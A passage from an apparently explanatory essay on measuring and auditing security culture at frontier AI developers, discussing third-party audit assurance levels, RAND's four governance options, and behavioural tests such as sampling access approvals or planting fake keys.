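A later experiment relied less on people's own accounts. Parsons, Calic and colleagues (2017) gave the HAIS-Q to 112 university students and tested how well they could recognise phishing emails. Students with higher HAIS-Q scores did better. This suggests that the questionnaire measures a real difference between individuals, at least in a laboratory and for phishing, which login keys already handle well.

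The nuclear study could not simply be repeated with AI developers. With twelve companies, a correlation would have to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, and there would be hardly any confirmed thefts to compare with the culture scores. Researchers could instead compare teams within one large company, using minor events as the outcome, such as how quickly people report a simulated attack. Until someone does this, the case for measuring culture at AI developers is mostly that it helps managers find specific problems, such as a vice-president whose staff are too afraid to report lost keys.

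### A proposal for outside auditors

A company that measures its own culture can keep an embarrassing result to itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to examine developers' safety and security practices. The auditors would check whether a company's claims are true and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

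The proposal by Brundage and colleagues covers whole companies as well as individual models, because a model that passes every test can still do harm if the company guards it badly or ignores its own procedures. Auditors would read governance records and interview staff. They would monitor fast-changing systems automatically and return after a major release or a serious incident. Slower-moving matters, including safety culture, would get thorough periodic reviews. Each finding would expire once the facts behind it changed.

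Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for all frontier developers. They want the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon, which would give auditors more access and make them less reliant on the company's claims. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

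These levels matter for culture because auditors learn little from staff interviews if managers can choose who speaks. An audit at the lowest level might confirm that a reporting channel exists, but to learn whether staff trust it, auditors would have to choose their own interviewees and see what happened to earlier reports.

Auditors who depend on a company for their income may hesitate to criticise it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Some of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that already assess AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and might gain work from the proposal.

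Developers have begun to give outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic says it is giving a METR team access similar to an employee's so that the team can evaluate the safety of Anthropic's systems. An evaluator who spends months inside a company might notice habits that a visiting auditor would miss, such as how staff talk about the security team at lunch. But she might also befriend staff and become reluctant to criticise them.

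### Four ways to govern developers' security

Someone also has to decide whether audits are compulsory and what happens to a company that fails one. In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards, in industries that include nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They found that these systems work less well if any of four elements is weak: a capable body in charge, clear requirements, checks on compliance, and penalties or other means of enforcement.

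They then described four options for frontier AI and judged the strengths and weaknesses of each.

| Option | How it would work | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new federal institute inspects all high-risk developers and can suspend their operations | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want to sell to the government must pass a security assessment | Medium | Medium | Medium |
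| Industry-led certification | A consortium sets standards and publishes a list of certified companies | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their own practices and can receive intelligence, tests and vetting | Low | Low | None |

Mitch and colleagues don't recommend one option for everybody. They think government enforcement may be justified if policymakers expect AI to become capable of catastrophic harm, while a milder view of the risk would favour a lighter system. Their ratings are judgements rather than measurements. Gifts from donors including Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, paid for the research, though RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings.

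The ranking might look different for culture than for controls. A federal inspector can force a company to encrypt its weights but can't make an engineer admit a mistake. Mitch and colleagues suggest that people may follow standards more sincerely if their industry helped write them. But only the government-enforced option they compare protects whistleblowers, who may be the best source of information about a company whose leaders ignore warnings. The fourth option would be useful alongside any of the others because it could give developers access to government vetting that they can't do themselves.

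SB 53 doesn't fit neatly into any of the four categories, because the state enforces a standard that each company writes for itself. This makes the burden on companies light, but two competitors can both obey the law while one protects its model weights much better than the other.

### Better habits or more paperwork?

A critic could say that none of this will change how people behave. On this view, companies will produce documents because auditors like them, and engineers will spend an afternoon each month filling in forms instead of fixing security holes. Brundage and colleagues themselves worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

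A review of procedural compliance can show whether a company met its deadlines without showing whether anyone reads an access request before approving it. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its policy about once a year, but limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". When the company examined its own compliance in 2024, the lapses it disclosed included completing some evaluations three days late. It responded by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six, because it thought rushed evaluations were worse. That change may have been sensible, and disclosing such a small lapse is a good habit.

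Outsiders can't tell from a company's documents whether its security controls work. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, disputed that Anthropic had met its ASL-3 security standard. Readers could compare the essay's argument with the wording of the policy, but they couldn't inspect the company's systems.

The objection is weaker against audits that test behaviour. Suppose an auditor picks 30 past approvals at random and asks each approver why the engineer needed access. If approvers had not read the request in 10% of cases, the sample would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one of them. If they had not read it in 1% of cases, the chance would be only 26%, so the auditor would need a much larger sample. Some approvers will have read the request and forgotten the reason, and others may invent one, but the auditor can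 compare their answers with what the engineer did next. Approvers who know an auditor may question them later also have a reason to read more carefully.

An auditor could also publish a harmless fake key where engineers will notice it, then time how long someone takes to report it. She could ask the last five people who reported a mistake whether they would report one again. Tests like these take a few days and require little writing from the company. Banks already accept much more intrusive tests, in which testers attack their live systems.

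Even good tests will lose value if too much depends on the results. A law that set a minimum culture score would give every manager a reason to raise the score in the quickest way possible. It makes more sense for the law to require conditions that an inspector can verify, such as a working reporting channel, protection from retaliation and access for auditors, and to punish companies that lie about them. The company and its auditor can then use surveys and behavioural tests to find weak spots. A bad result should not lead to a fine, but the board should see it and ask six months later what has changed.
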